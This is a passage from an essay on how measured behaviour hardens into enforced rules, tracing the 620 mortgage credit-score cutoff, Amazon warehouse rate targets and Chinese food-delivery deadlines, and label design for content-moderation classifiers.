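Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae are government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, which frees the lenders' money for new loans. Bubb and Kaufman's *Securitization and Moral Hazard* traces the 620 cutoff to a letter that Freddie Mac sent to lenders in 1995. Freddie Mac told them to do a basic review of applicants who scored above 660 and to look at the whole credit history of those between 620 and 660. Lenders were to be cautious and particularly thorough with applicants below 620, because without extenuating circumstances such a score strongly suggested that the borrower "does not show sufficient willingness to repay as agreed". Freddie Mac was treating the score as evidence of the borrower's will, although it measured how often people with similar records had got into trouble, which could happen through illness or unemployment.

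Fannie Mae soon adopted the same thresholds. Before it did, according to a later article by Poon, which Bubb and Kaufman cite, it had been flooded with loans that passed its own guidelines but that Freddie Mac had already rejected.

Neither company called 620 a minimum. In its 1997 guidance, Fannie Mae told underwriters, the people who decide on loan applications, to use good judgement about each applicant's circumstances. It also said, "We do not specify a minimum FICO Bureau Score". In legal terms, lenders had a rule for when to look harder at an application and a standard for deciding it. Both companies kept reminding lenders of this in the late 1990s, which suggests that some were already treating 620 as a minimum.

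Software then spread the cutoff. In 1995 Fannie Mae released Desktop Underwriter and Freddie Mac released Loan Prospector, programs that assess an applicant's details and can recommend only approval or a closer look. They calculated risk as a smooth function of the score, but additional rules overrode the result for certain categories, including scores under 620. An applicant at 619 was therefore noticeably more likely than one at 620 to be marked "refer", which meant that the lender underwrote the loan manually, collecting more documents, asking about past trouble and perhaps interviewing the applicant. Lenders used the programs even for loans that neither company would buy, so the cutoff reached parts of the market that the guidance had never covered.

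Some lenders went further on their own. Keys and colleagues surveyed the lending criteria of several of the 50 largest subprime lenders, which served riskier borrowers, and found that nearly all used 620 as a cutoff. One advertised that every loan below 620 needed a second review, with "no exceptions". The rule still only required more scrutiny, but staff could no longer choose when to apply it.

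Until 2008, Fannie Mae had no minimum credit score for the loans it bought. After the housing crash it set one at 580, then raised it to 620 in 2009. A spokesman told HousingWire that recent loans with scores below 620 had become seriously delinquent about nine times as often as its other purchases. Mortgage Daily reported that the change would take effect with a new version of Desktop Underwriter on the weekend of 12 December. From then on, a score of 619 made a loan ineligible regardless of the down payment, with some exceptions for manually underwritten loans.

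Lenders meanwhile introduced progressively higher minimums of their own, as Laufer and Paciorek (2016) documented in *The Effects of Mortgage Credit Availability*. They had reason to be stricter than Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac required, because either company can make a lender buy back a loan that turns out to breach its guidelines. Pew Charitable Trusts (2026) attributes many lenders' extra requirements, called overlays, to fear of such losses and of lawsuits. A loan officer who approved a deserving applicant with a score of 615 earned no more than the usual fee, but exposed his employer to a claim if she didn't repay.

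### What replaced 620

Fannie Mae removed the minimum credit score for loan files created in Desktop Underwriter from 16 November 2025. Its *Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes* (2025) describe the replacement as "a minimum credit risk standard" based on the program's own evaluation of the borrower's credit. Freddie Mac had made a similar change earlier that year. The companies' regulator told National Mortgage News that this did not relax underwriting (*Fannie Mae updates credit score language in DU update*). Its stated reason was that the companies would no longer accept only one kind of score. Since April 2026, Fannie Mae has allowed a competing score, VantageScore 4.0 (Fannie Mae, 2026).

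The change therefore replaced a threshold on one number with a threshold on a combination of factors. It could help someone with a poor score but an otherwise good record. A loan officer quoted in WTOP's *Fannie Mae Drops Minimum FICO Score Requirement* (2025) thought that an applicant at 597 might now be approved, but that people below 620 often have late payments or debts in collection that would stop the program from approving them anyway. The new threshold is also harder for applicants to see. An applicant at 619 used to know she was one point short, but as Pew points out, how the program works is not public, even though about 87% of American mortgages from 2018 to 2024 went through it or one of three similar systems.

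Other companies kept minimums. Pennymac, which buys loans from smaller lenders, dropped its minimum for standard loans but kept 620 for one refinancing product (*Fannie Mae Minimum Credit Score Updates*, 2025). Borrowers with small down payments usually need mortgage insurance, and insurers lowered their minimums instead of removing them. Essent (2025) went from 620 to 600 for loans that the software approved. Arch MI (2025) made the same reduction for ordinary one-family homes, but on the same day it withdrew a provision that had let some loans in below the minimum if Desktop Underwriter approved them. The next year, the lender Newrez set a minimum of 600 for loans that need insurance, to match the insurers (*Mortgage Insurance Minimum Credit Score Requirements*, 2026).

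The hard minimum had lasted almost sixteen years. Over a longer period, from 2000 to 2024, home-purchase loans to borrowers with middling scores (601 to 660) fell from 1.08 million to 293,000, according to Pew, and from 22.3% to 9.5% of all home-purchase loans. Rising scores across the population explain only part of this decline. Between 2005 and 2024, the share of adults scoring 600 to 699 fell by 2.3 percentage points, while their share of mortgages fell by 13.3 points.

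These figures fit the fifth step, hardening, but the crash and the regulation that followed would have made lenders more cautious with or without scores. Lenders also became more lenient in other ways. For example, the average borrower in 2024 had more debt relative to income than in 1998. But lenders accepted a narrower range of credit histories, and Pew finds that savings or a modest loan often can't make up for a damaged or missing history. In the 1990s, by contrast, scoring had loosened lending. Lenders trusted a good score enough to accept larger debts and smaller down payments, and the new software helped them lend to more people.

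### Why defaults jump at 620

If lenders treated everyone alike, the number of loans should change smoothly from one score to the next, and borrowers at 620 should default very slightly less often than borrowers at 619. Keys and colleagues examined more than a million subprime home-purchase loans from 2001 to 2006 that lenders had sold to investors. Among loans with little or no proof of income, there were on average about 110% more just above 620 than just below. The loans just above 620 also defaulted more often, by 10–25% of an average default rate of 5%, or roughly half a percentage point to one point.

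They blamed securitization, the bundling of loans for sale to investors. They argued that investors had adopted 620 as a rule of thumb and bought loans above it more readily. A lender who expected to sell a loan would lose little if it went bad, and so had less reason to check whether the borrower's job was secure. As evidence, they reported that the jump in the number of loans shrank while strict lending laws in Georgia and New Jersey made loans harder to sell.

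Bubb and Kaufman accepted that lenders screened borrowers with scores above 620 less carefully but disputed the reason. Their data included loans that lenders had kept, so they could check whether lenders sold a larger share of loans above 620. Among loans from 2003 to 2007 that were small enough for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy, they counted a loan as a default if the borrower fell at least 61 days behind within three years.

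| Cutoff | Default rate before the jump | Jump in default rate | Change in share of loans sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 620 | 23.2% | +3.3 points | −0.6 points |
| 660 | 15.3% | +2.1 points | −0.2 points |

Default rates rose at both cutoffs, although lenders sold about the same share of the loans. Among larger mortgages, the number of loans rose from 1,530 at a score of 619 to 3,238 at 620. The default rate rose by 3.4 percentage points and the share sold by 2. Bubb and Kaufman concluded that lenders were following the guidance and the software, which required them to investigate below 620 and allowed them to stop above it.

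A small model in their paper shows why that could be sensible. Let x be the probability that an applicant repays, c the cost of investigating her as a fraction of the loan, and s the chance that an investigation exposes someone who would default. In the model a defaulter pays back nothing. Investigating saves the lender (1 − x)s on average and costs c, so it is worthwhile when

x < 1 − c/s

Suppose an investigation costs 1% of the loan and catches half of the future defaulters. The lender should then investigate everyone with less than a 98% chance of repaying. Just above that cutoff, 2% of loans default. Applicants just below it are practically identical, but only about 1% of their loans default because the lender investigates them and rejects the defaulters it catches.

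Keys and colleagues replied that Bubb and Kaufman had treated two separate markets as one. One market supplied Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the other supplied private investors, and only the second used the 620 rule. Bubb and Kaufman (2011), in *Further Investigations into the Origin of Credit Score Cutoff Rules*, answered that 18% of the loans in their main sample had belonged to both kinds of buyer at different times. They also cited Keys and colleagues' figures for a single lender, where the share of loans sold rose by 1.7 percentage points at 620 and the default rate rose by 10 points from about 12%. So small a change in sales seems unlikely to have had so large an effect. The Georgia and New Jersey laws aimed to prevent bad loans directly, and the share of loans sold did not fall while they were in force.

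The loans that lenders kept are especially hard for the securitization theory to explain. Their number also jumped at a score of 620, and their default rate rose there by 6.5 percentage points. By the reasoning of Keys and colleagues, this would prove that lenders become careless when they *keep* their loans. The jump in loan numbers also grew from 1997 to 2010, although the private market collapsed in 2008. Fannie Mae's new minimum must account for some of the jump in 2010, but not for the growth before it. Bubb and Kaufman explain the cutoff better, although being able to sell loans easily may still have made some lenders more careless.

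On either account, the rule disrupted the score's ranking of loans by risk. A higher score should mean a safer loan, yet loans just above 620 were riskier than those just below, because lenders had checked them less. This is a small, local case of counterperformativity. The applicants had not changed, and the score may have ranked them well. But an analyst who fitted a new model to these loans, without knowing how closely lenders had checked each one, would conclude that crossing 620 makes people less reliable.

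### Whether borrowers adjusted

The fourth step requires people to conform. Few borrowers can move a score by a few chosen points, and according to Keys and colleagues, improving one takes three to six months. But among government-insured mortgages from 2008 and 2009, Bubb and Kaufman found far more loans at exactly 620 and 660 than at the scores on either side. They suggest that some people waited to apply until they reached the threshold.

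Tatiana Homonoff, Rachel O'Brien and Abigail Sussman tested the effect of knowing one's credit score in *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (2021), a field experiment with more than 400,000 student-loan borrowers. The lender messaged a randomly chosen group to say that they could look up their score. These borrowers then paid late less often than the others, and their scores rose. In a survey, they were also less likely to overestimate their score, so some had probably thought their credit was better than it was.

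The messages were assigned at random, so the borrowers who didn't get them show what would have happened without the messages. Most evidence about scoring lacks this comparison. But the average effects were small, and the messages carried no new penalty or cutoff. The results show that people adjust to a measure when somebody draws their attention to it, much as the visitors in the parking garage responded to litter. A borrower who raises her score by paying on time has become a better payer, so these borrowers didn't make the score less accurate by trying to raise it. Parents who buy books to get a more favorable result from a model do make its measure less accurate.

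The score also rewards behaviour that has less to do with keeping promises. Pew notes that it favours people who have borrowed for a long time, use mainstream financial products and stay well below their credit limits. Someone who has always paid cash has broken no promise to a lender, but she may have no score. To satisfy a lender, she has to borrow money she doesn't need and have her repayments recorded.

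In the 2022 version of their study, Laufer and Paciorek found that having a credit score below lenders' minimums sharply reduced people's borrowing for up to two years, and that access to a new mortgage made people less likely to fall behind on their other debts. Being refused a loan may therefore make an applicant more likely to miss payments, which would make her low score more accurate.

### Credit reports without a cutoff

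Some American employers check job applicants' credit, using a report that lists debts and late payments but gives no score. For *The Art of Deciding with Data* (2019), the sociologist Barbara Kiviat interviewed people who make hiring decisions. She found that they used considerable discretion in reading the reports rather than a cutoff like 620, which suggests that repayment data do not become rules by themselves. They often looked for the reason behind a bad debt and asked the candidate to explain it. They might excuse a debt caused by medical bills or a divorce, but not one caused by careless spending.

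The second step does not hold here because no threshold separates acceptable reports from unacceptable ones. The fifth does not hold either, because exceptions are an ordinary part of the process. Someone can still lose a job over a bad report, so there are penalties without a rule. This resembles Freddie Mac's original instructions for applicants below 620, which also covered extenuating circumstances.

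Several differences between employers and mortgage lenders could explain this. Employers have no number to set a cutoff on, nobody has shown them which debts predict a bad employee, and no outside buyer can demand a refund if a recruit proves unsatisfactory. The comparison can't separate these causes, but the history of 620 suggests that the last matters a great deal. Freddie Mac's letter included a number but still allowed lenders to use their judgement, and they had more reason to stop doing so once an exception could cost them the price of a house.

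Employers who used discretion were still unfair, because a candidate's chances depended on whether the interviewer found her story sympathetic. Candidates could not know in advance which stories would seem sympathetic.

### Prejudice and the case for scoring

Mortgage lending has long had the same problem. In *Mortgage Lending in Boston* (1996), Alicia Munnell and colleagues compared applicants in 1990, before scoring had spread through the mortgage business. After allowing for differences in finances, credit history and property, they found that lenders refused Black and Hispanic applicants about 8 percentage points more often than white ones. A loan officer may be swayed by an applicant's accent, but a scoring formula has no information about it. Congress had banned discrimination in lending in the 1970s, and the regulations under that law explicitly recognized statistically sound scoring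 systems.

Direct comparisons also favour the software. *Automated Underwriting in Mortgage Lending* (2002), by Susan Wharton Gates, Vanessa Gail Perry and Peter Zorn, reported that Freddie Mac's program predicted defaults better than human underwriters and would have approved more applicants, including more minority applicants. Freddie Mac had an interest in that result, but one would expect the same result if the underwriters had been rejecting people on hunches.

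Credit scores carry earlier disadvantage forward. Pew reports that 37.5% of Black mortgage borrowers from 2013 to 2023 had scores between 600 and 699, against 19.5% of all borrowers, so a strict cutoff in that range affects Black borrowers disproportionately even when lenders apply it identically to everyone. Scores also help predict default. Of the loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought between 1999 and 2024, 6.5% of those to borrowers with scores below 620 ended in default, compared with 0.4% at scores of 760 to 779.

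This argument is a good defence of using prediction instead of a loan officer's opinion, but a much weaker defence of a single minimum. Bubb and Kaufman doubt that 620 was ever the ideal line, since the best cutoff would vary with the rest of the application. The Daily Economy similarly argues in *Fannie Mae Set to Scrap 620 Credit Score Minimum* that a company that can estimate risk from a whole application doesn't need an arbitrary minimum, because a large down payment may offset a low score. But a published minimum does protect applicants from favouritism. If a lender turns away an applicant because of her score of 640, she can point to the published 620, which she couldn't do if the standard were hidden inside a program.

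### Whether repayment was a convention

Repayment hardly counts as a convention. A borrower who pays her mortgage has signed a contract, wants to keep her house and probably thinks that she ought to pay, and none of these reasons disappears if her neighbours stop paying. Lewis's definition also requires an equally good alternative that everyone could have settled on, and repayment has none. Other people's behaviour does have some influence. Luigi Guiso, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales surveyed American households for *The Determinants of Attitudes toward Strategic Default on Mortgages* (2013) and found that people who knew someone who had defaulted by choice were more willing to do so themselves. But most respondents thought it wrong to default if one could afford to pay. Repayment was an injunctive norm backed by law long before anyone scored it, so scoring did not turn a convention into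 a rule.

The 620 cutoff is a much better candidate for a convention among lenders and loan buyers. A cutoff of 615 or 625 would have worked about as well. Once Freddie Mac chose 620, Fannie Mae had reason to choose it too, because a laxer buyer would attract the loans that the other had refused. Lenders then had reason to follow both. Their motives didn't purely match Lewis's definition, since contracts and software also pushed them toward 620, but each company's best choice depended on what the others were doing. The regularity that hardened was in how lenders treated scores, and it began only after the score existed.

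## Algorithmic management: how measured work became required work

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, time and judge work. Warehouse and delivery software records each task within seconds, so an employer can work out how long a task took last month and require that time this month. This feedback is faster than in credit scoring, where a mortgage lender may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays. The workers whose speed sets the standard also have to meet it, and if they hurry to do so, their faster times may lead to a stricter standard.

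### Amazon's warehouse rates

Many jobs in an Amazon warehouse involve scanning items, and the company records the time of each scan. A worker's rate is the number of items she handles per hour. In a lawsuit by warehouse workers, Alexsis Stephens, one of Amazon's directors of human resources, gave sworn evidence about how the company used these rates before the pandemic (*Declaration of Alexsis Stephens*, 2020). For each type of task, Amazon took the rates of the previous five weeks and set the target at the 25th percentile, the rate that 75% of workers already met or exceeded. It usually updated the target at least once a quarter, and could do so weekly in busy seasons.

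Only the slowest 5% became eligible for a warning, so a worker could miss the target without risking one. Software drafted the warnings, and managers reviewed the drafts each week and often dropped them. Before giving any negative feedback, a manager had to ask the worker what had gone wrong.

Amazon's practice illustrates the first two steps of the thesis. The company measured what most workers did, a descriptive norm, and made it the expected pace. It told Reuters that its goals were "fair and based on what the majority of the team is actually accomplishing".

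A target like this does not necessarily rise. If eight packers pack 80, 90, 100, 110, 120, 130, 140 and 150 boxes an hour, six of them manage 100 or more, so the target is 100. If the two slowest speed up to exactly 100, the next target is still 100. But if the three slowest speed up to 105 to be safe, the next target is 105.

The threshold for warnings is harsher, because there is always a slowest 5%. A borrower with a score of 640 clears a cutoff of 620 whatever other people's scores are, but no particular rate makes a packer safe. She has to work faster than some of her colleagues, who have the same reason to speed up. In practice the rule may have been milder. *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the US Senate's labour committee (HELP), cites an internal document from 2020 according to which the system picked out workers whose rate was at most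 half the expected rate.

The Brussels Times' *Amazon warehouse visit highlights need for EU workplace AI rules, says MEP* (2026) reports that workers complained to members of the European Parliament about rising targets, while Amazon's management denied monitoring individuals at all. In a letter to three members of Congress, Amazon (2020) wrote that it frequently lowered targets. It gave the example of its warehouse in Fall River, Massachusetts, where some packers complained that their products were too large for the target, and Amazon reduced it after checking the data. Determining whether targets rise over time would require years of records for a single job at a single site, including any changes in its equipment.

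### Warnings, dismissals and time off task

The parties also disagree about what happens to slow workers. In 2018 a lawyer for Amazon told the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that hears complaints about unfair labour practices, that the system generated warnings and dismissals without input from supervisors. According to CBS News' *Amazon under fire for software that recommends firing workers*, the company had dismissed about 300 full-time workers at its Baltimore site for inefficiency in roughly a year, about a tenth of the workforce. Amazon denied that software alone fired anybody and, according to KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot*, said its outside lawyer had got it wrong. Stephens's account supports the denial, but she was also speaking for Amazon.

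Reuters later examined personnel files that Amazon had disclosed in another case before the board. At a Staten Island warehouse with about 5,300 employees, the company issued more than 13,000 "disciplines", including warnings, suspensions and dismissals, in the year to April 2020. Many may not have concerned speed, since Amazon said most of its critical feedback was about attendance. But one New Jersey worker received a warning in 2017 for scanning 164 items an hour when the target was about 175. He can't have been among the slowest 5% unless his colleagues all worked at nearly the same speed. Amazon replied that such write-ups did not reflect its current policies, and that some managers had disciplined people when they should have coached them.

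The letter to Congress gives much lower numbers. By 21 October 2020, Amazon had dismissed two of its about 3,800 workers in Fall River for missing targets and 25 for "time off task". However, Amazon had stopped enforcing its speed targets from 18 March to 6 October because of the pandemic, so the figure of two covers only about three months of enforcement.

In 2020 Amazon's software calculated time off task by adding up every gap of more than five minutes between a worker's scans, excluding scheduled breaks. According to Stephens, a worker risked discipline only if her total exceeded 30 minutes and was the highest among workers doing the same type of task that shift. Amazon has since changed the definition so that time off task begins after an hour of unexplained idleness, though shorter periods can still bring a warning.

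Scanner data shows when a worker stopped scanning but not why, so a manager has to decide which gaps to excuse. In December 2023, according to records that the Senate HELP Committee obtained, a worker explained that 48 idle minutes were due to several trips to the toilet. The manager excused 14 minutes for the walk there and back and issued a written warning for the other 34.

### Delivery times on Chinese food platforms

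In September 2020 the Chinese magazine Renwu published the results of a six-month investigation into Meituan and Ele.me, the country's two main food-delivery platforms. Chuang (2020), a collective that writes about China, translated it into English. A former manager of a Meituan delivery station recalled three company notices telling riders to speed up. The maximum time allowed for a 3-kilometre delivery fell from 60 minutes in 2016 to 45 in 2017 and 38 in 2018. Across the industry, the average delivery time fell by 10 minutes between 2016 and 2019.

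A freelance rider who was even a minute late lost half the fee. Full-time riders normally had to keep late orders to 3% or less, and if they didn't, everyone at the station could earn less, including the supervisor. Stations in the bottom tenth of their region risked closure, so here too people had to outperform others as well as meet a target.

Riders made up time by breaking traffic laws. One in Shanghai estimated that riding against the traffic saved him five minutes an order, and another thought he would deliver half as many orders if he obeyed the law. A Beijing rider, whom the magazine calls Zhu Dahe, obeyed every rule at first and lost pay for lateness every day. Later he too rode against the traffic, and said he could feel at ease when his fellow riders were all going the wrong way with him. The deadlines had helped to create a new descriptive norm on the road.

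The app's time estimates made it hard for riders to obey traffic laws. A blogger who worked for Meituan for a few days found that the app gave her walking directions and calculated the time for the shortest route, even when most of it ran against traffic. Delivery records have a similar defect because they show how long a trip took but not whether the rider ran red lights. If a platform sets deadlines from such trips, a rider who stops at the lights will count as slow.

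Sun Ping, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, blamed shrinking time limits for the rise in accidents. Caixin Global (2020) cites police figures for Shanghai, where parcel and food couriers were involved in 325 accidents in the first half of 2019, with five deaths and 324 injuries. These figures can't show how much of the danger came from shorter deadlines, because the number of deliveries was also growing.

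Both platforms responded within two days. Sixth Tone reported that Ele.me would stop punishing couriers for lateness if they had good records, and that Meituan would add an eight-minute buffer. Ele.me also let customers offer to wait five or ten minutes longer, which critics saw as making customers responsible for couriers' safety.

The following year, in July 2021, the State Administration for Market Regulation and six other agencies told food platforms not to use the "strictest algorithm" to set standards for riders, but to choose a moderate value and relax delivery times where appropriate. The instruction let platforms keep deriving standards from data and limited only how demanding those standards could be. Meituan later promised that by the end of 2025 it would stop docking riders' pay for late deliveries. Riders would still have deadlines, and a platform can still give fewer orders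 to those who miss them.

### A deadline that falls by itself

Suppose that a platform sets each month's deadline equal to the previous month's average delivery time, and that riders finish 5% early to be safe. With a deadline of 40 minutes they take 38, which becomes the next deadline. They then take 36.1 minutes, and the month after that 34.3. After n months the deadline in minutes is

40 × 0.95ⁿ

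which is 21.6 after a year. Nobody at the platform has decided to speed the riders up. Each deadline accurately describes the month before, and no rider is ever late. In the terms of performative prediction the sensitivity is 0.95, so retraining converges, but the stable point is a delivery time of zero.

Since nobody can deliver a meal in zero minutes, at least one of the assumptions must eventually prove false. Riders may reach a physical limit. If no one can make the trip in under 30 minutes, the deadline reaches 30 after six months and stays there. By then the riders have no safety margin, so a slow lift makes them late.

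Late orders can also keep the deadline from falling, provided the platform includes them in the average. If the deadline is 40 minutes and nine riders arrive 2 minutes early while a tenth arrives 18 minutes late, the average is still 40 minutes. The deadline starts falling again if the platform discards late orders as exceptional, or if riders who are often late quit.

The platform could instead add an allowance of about 5.3% to the average, which would exactly offset the riders' margin and keep the deadline at 40 minutes.

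Finally, the riders could stop finishing early. Factory workers paid by the piece held back in this way long before delivery apps. The sociologist Donald Roy, who worked in an American machine shop in 1944 and 1945, described the practice in *Quota Restriction and Goldbricking in a Machine Shop* (1952). His fellow machinists limited their output because they expected management to cut the piece rate for any job on which they earned too much. Their limit was an injunctive norm, and they soon reproached a newcomer who worked too fast. Holding back is harder for delivery riders, who compete for orders and may hardly know one another. Several told Renwu that if one rider refused a delivery, another would take it.

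### When workers cannot see the standard

The riders in the example know their deadline, but the freelancers in *The Invisible Cage* (2021) did not know what they had to achieve. Hatim Rahman studied them for more than three years. They found clients through an online labour platform where most ratings had bunched near the top. To tell freelancers apart, the platform introduced a new score with a secret formula. Some freelancers experimented with ways to raise their scores, while others did less on the platform for fear of lowering them. Their response depended partly on how much they relied on the platform and whether their score had already dropped.

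The fourth step, conformity, requires a standard that people can identify. The freelancers Rahman studied felt controlled by the score but could only guess how to get a good one, and their guesses differed. People may therefore work in more varied ways under a secret standard than under a published one without being any freer.

Some Amazon workers can see their rate on a screen throughout the shift, while others told the Senate committee's staff that they heard about a slow day only days or weeks later. To defend themselves, one worker timed everything on her watch and another carried a notebook. According to SupplyChainBrain's *Amazon Fined Nearly $6M over Warehouse Quotas in California*, another worker was written up for missing her target by one point when she hadn't known what the target was.

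Workers who know the standard can sometimes make the record show that they met it when they didn't. Some Chinese riders marked orders as delivered while they were still waiting for the lift. This protected their pay, but the recorded delivery times were shorter than the actual ones. If the platform uses those times to set later deadlines, the deadlines become harder to meet honestly.

### Targets the firm would have set anyway

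Employers imposed targets on workers long before they had predictive software. The engineer Frederick Taylor was timing steelworkers with a stopwatch in the nineteenth century. If a firm would have demanded the same pace without a model, it is using software to enforce its own order, and the model has not turned a norm into a rule.

The Chinese case is open to this objection. Meituan's station managers received notices to speed up, which suggests that someone at the company had decided on the cuts. In 2016 its founder was already advertising deliveries within 28 minutes. A year later its engineers wrote that better dispatching let four riders do the work of five, and they listed lower costs among their aims. Managers may still have used the records to judge how far they could shorten the deadline before too many riders were late. But nobody has shown that Meituan's deadlines fell automatically,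 as in the example.

Amazon's 25th-percentile target is a better answer to the objection. The company chose the formula but calculated the number from how its workers performed. If they had all worked more slowly for five weeks, the target would have fallen, whereas a number ordered by headquarters would have stayed the same. Other parts of Amazon's system look more like Taylor's. One former worker had a card that divided packing a box into steps and allowed 37 seconds in total, whether the box held one item or thirty.

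Amazon paused discipline for slow work in 2020, and an internal study called Project Soteria concluded that the pause reduced the risk of injury. According to ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns*, the researchers wanted to make the change permanent, but company leaders refused because it might harm productivity. Amazon calls the Senate report's main premise "fundamentally flawed". If the study was right, the threat of discipline had been changing how people worked, though the pandemic also changed much else during the pause.

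A second finding from the same period supports the objection. When managers could not write workers up for speed, they wrote up more of them for behaviour, attendance and safety. Amazon might therefore have issued some of its write-ups for slowness under another heading even if it had never calculated a rate.

### Disclosure in California, human review in Europe

California passed the first American law on warehouse quotas in 2021. It requires employers to tell workers in writing how many tasks they must complete and how they may be disciplined if they don't. The required speed also must not be dangerous or keep workers from meals, rest breaks or the toilet, according to KQED's *California Fines Amazon Nearly $6 Million for Breaking Warehouse Worker Safety Rules*. New York, Oregon and Washington have passed similar laws, and Littler's *Warehouse Quota Notice Laws* also lists Rhode Island.

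In 2024 the state fined Amazon $5,901,700 for failing to give such notice at two warehouses, which 404 Media breaks down into 59,017 violations at $100 each. Amazon appealed and argued that it had no fixed quotas because it judged workers against their peers. The labor commissioner replied that the law covers any pace that workers must keep to avoid discipline. Under that definition, a description of what co-workers do becomes a quota once the employer penalises people for falling short of it.

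Amazon can easily disclose the 25th-percentile target because it knows the number in advance. Disclosing the cutoff for the slowest 5% is harder because nobody knows it until the week is over. An employer can explain how the cutoff is set but can't give workers a number to aim at. Disclosure also wouldn't stop deadlines from getting shorter, since the riders in the example know every deadline they face. The ban on dangerous speeds could stop this if inspectors enforced it.

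The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, relies more on human review. It covers about 43 million people who work through digital platforms, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that platforms must tell workers about their automated systems, and that workers can contest significant decisions and have a person review them. Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. When a worker asks for a review, the platform must reply in writing within two weeks and give reasons.

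A rider who was late because of a broken lift could use this procedure to recover a deduction, but the next rider in the same building would still face the same deadline. Two other provisions are relevant to the deadline itself. One forbids platforms to use automated systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers, and the other requires them to evaluate the effects of those systems at least every two years.

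Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and only four did so in time (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*). The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli named Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as having done so. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which is listed with those three in the keywords of an article by Haász (2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). About half of the other countries were still debating bills. In Germany, the chamber that represents the federal states was still asking the government for a draft that autumn (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026, *Employees without Employers*). It also wanted food platforms to employ their riders directly instead of through subcontractors.

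The directive does not protect Amazon's warehouse staff, who are not platform workers. Li Andersson, the member of the European Parliament who presented the report on Amazon's warehouses in November 2026, wants EU rules on algorithmic management for other workplaces too. She complained that people who work faster then have to work faster still.

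## Content moderation: how spotting a feature became finding a violation

Content moderation means finding posts that break a platform's rules and removing or hiding them. Large platforms carry too many posts for people to read, so nearly all of them rely first on classifiers, models that sort posts into categories or score them. A classifier for threats or insults has to learn from examples, usually posts labeled by paid workers, and what it learns depends on the question those workers answered.

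A platform could ask workers whether a comment contains obscene language (a feature) or whether it breaks a rule against obscene language (a violation). If the rule bans only obscene language, the two questions should get the same answer, but people answer them differently.

### One comment, two questions

In *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023), Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues tested this with four invented codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet code for a block of flats, and guidelines for an online forum. Each code named three features, any one of which was a breach. A dog broke the pet code if it was large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking. A comment broke the forum guidelines if it was threatening, used obscene language, or was negative about race, religion or a similar personal characteristic.

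For each code, the researchers collected 2,000 photographs or comments. Twenty people looked at each item and, without seeing the rule, ticked which of the three features it had. If someone ticked any feature, the researchers counted that person as having found a violation. Another twenty people read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then ticked the features that justified their answer.

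In all four settings, answers about features implied a violation more often than direct judgments found one. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The gap was widest where people disagreed about the facts. For 63% of the meals on which at least a fifth of the feature labels disagreed with the rest, asking about features and asking about violations produced significantly different results.

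The researchers then trained models on each set of labels and tested how well they predicted whether people would find a violation. The models trained on feature labels were less accurate and found too many violations. They lost as much accuracy as they would have if 20–40% label noise had been added, or if between half and 95% of the training data had been removed. For comments, switching a small language model from feature labels to violation labels improved its accuracy by 5.5%, while using a larger model with the feature labels improved it by only 2.1%.

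Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge. A mistake about a feature merely misdescribes a comment, but a mistaken finding of violation may harm whoever wrote it. Suppose a labeller thinks there is a probability p that a comment is obscene. Let a be the cost of condemning an innocent comment and b the cost of letting a guilty one pass. Condemning it has an expected cost of (1 − p)a and letting it pass has an expected cost of pb, so she should condemn it only when

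p > a/(a + b)

If condemning an innocent comment is as bad as missing a violation, a labeller should be more than 50% sure before she calls a comment a violation. If condemning an innocent comment is three times as bad, she should be more than 75% sure. In that case, she would label a comment that she thinks is 60% likely to be obscene as obscene, but not as a violation. A model trained only on the first label has no data on the second, so a platform that treats every obscene comment as a violation becomes stricter than its own labellers, though nobody decided it should be.

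The experiment doesn't prove that this is the reason, but it makes some other explanations less likely. For example, the people who saw the rule might have answered differently because they had more context. To test this, the researchers told a third group what the labels were for, such as deciding whether comments were respectful, and this group's answers still differed from those of the people who saw the rule. Asking whether an item complied with the rule, instead of whether it broke it, made no significant difference, and neither did asking for the reasons before the verdict.

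A larger doubt is whether the result carries over to real moderation. The codes were fictional, the labels had no real consequences, and all the labellers came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The researchers also picked items in which at least one feature was arguably present, whereas most posts on a real platform are plainly harmless. The effect was weakest in the setting most like moderation, where only 3.5% of the comments received significantly different labels. That figure probably understates the difference, because comparing twenty people with twenty others can detect only a large gap on any one comment.

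### Opinions and guidelines

How much labellers agree also depends on what they are asked. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of instructing them. Under descriptive instructions, labellers give their own opinions, which suits a survey of what people find hateful. Under prescriptive instructions, they apply one set of written guidelines whatever they think, which suits a company enforcing its policy. The researchers complain that most datasets do neither, so the labels don't represent the range of opinion or consistently follow any one standard.

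They gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 people. They measured agreement as a percentage and by Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
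| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

A short definition did not improve agreement. People given one seem to have kept using their own opinions, much as drivers would if the only speed limit were "reasonable".

Balagopalan and colleagues point out that even labellers with detailed guidelines in Röttger's experiment were judging a feature, whether a post met the criteria for hate speech. Nobody in the experiment had to decide whether a post broke a forum's rules. Detailed guidelines make labellers more consistent, but labellers may therefore agree on a stricter line than they would draw if they were judging violations.

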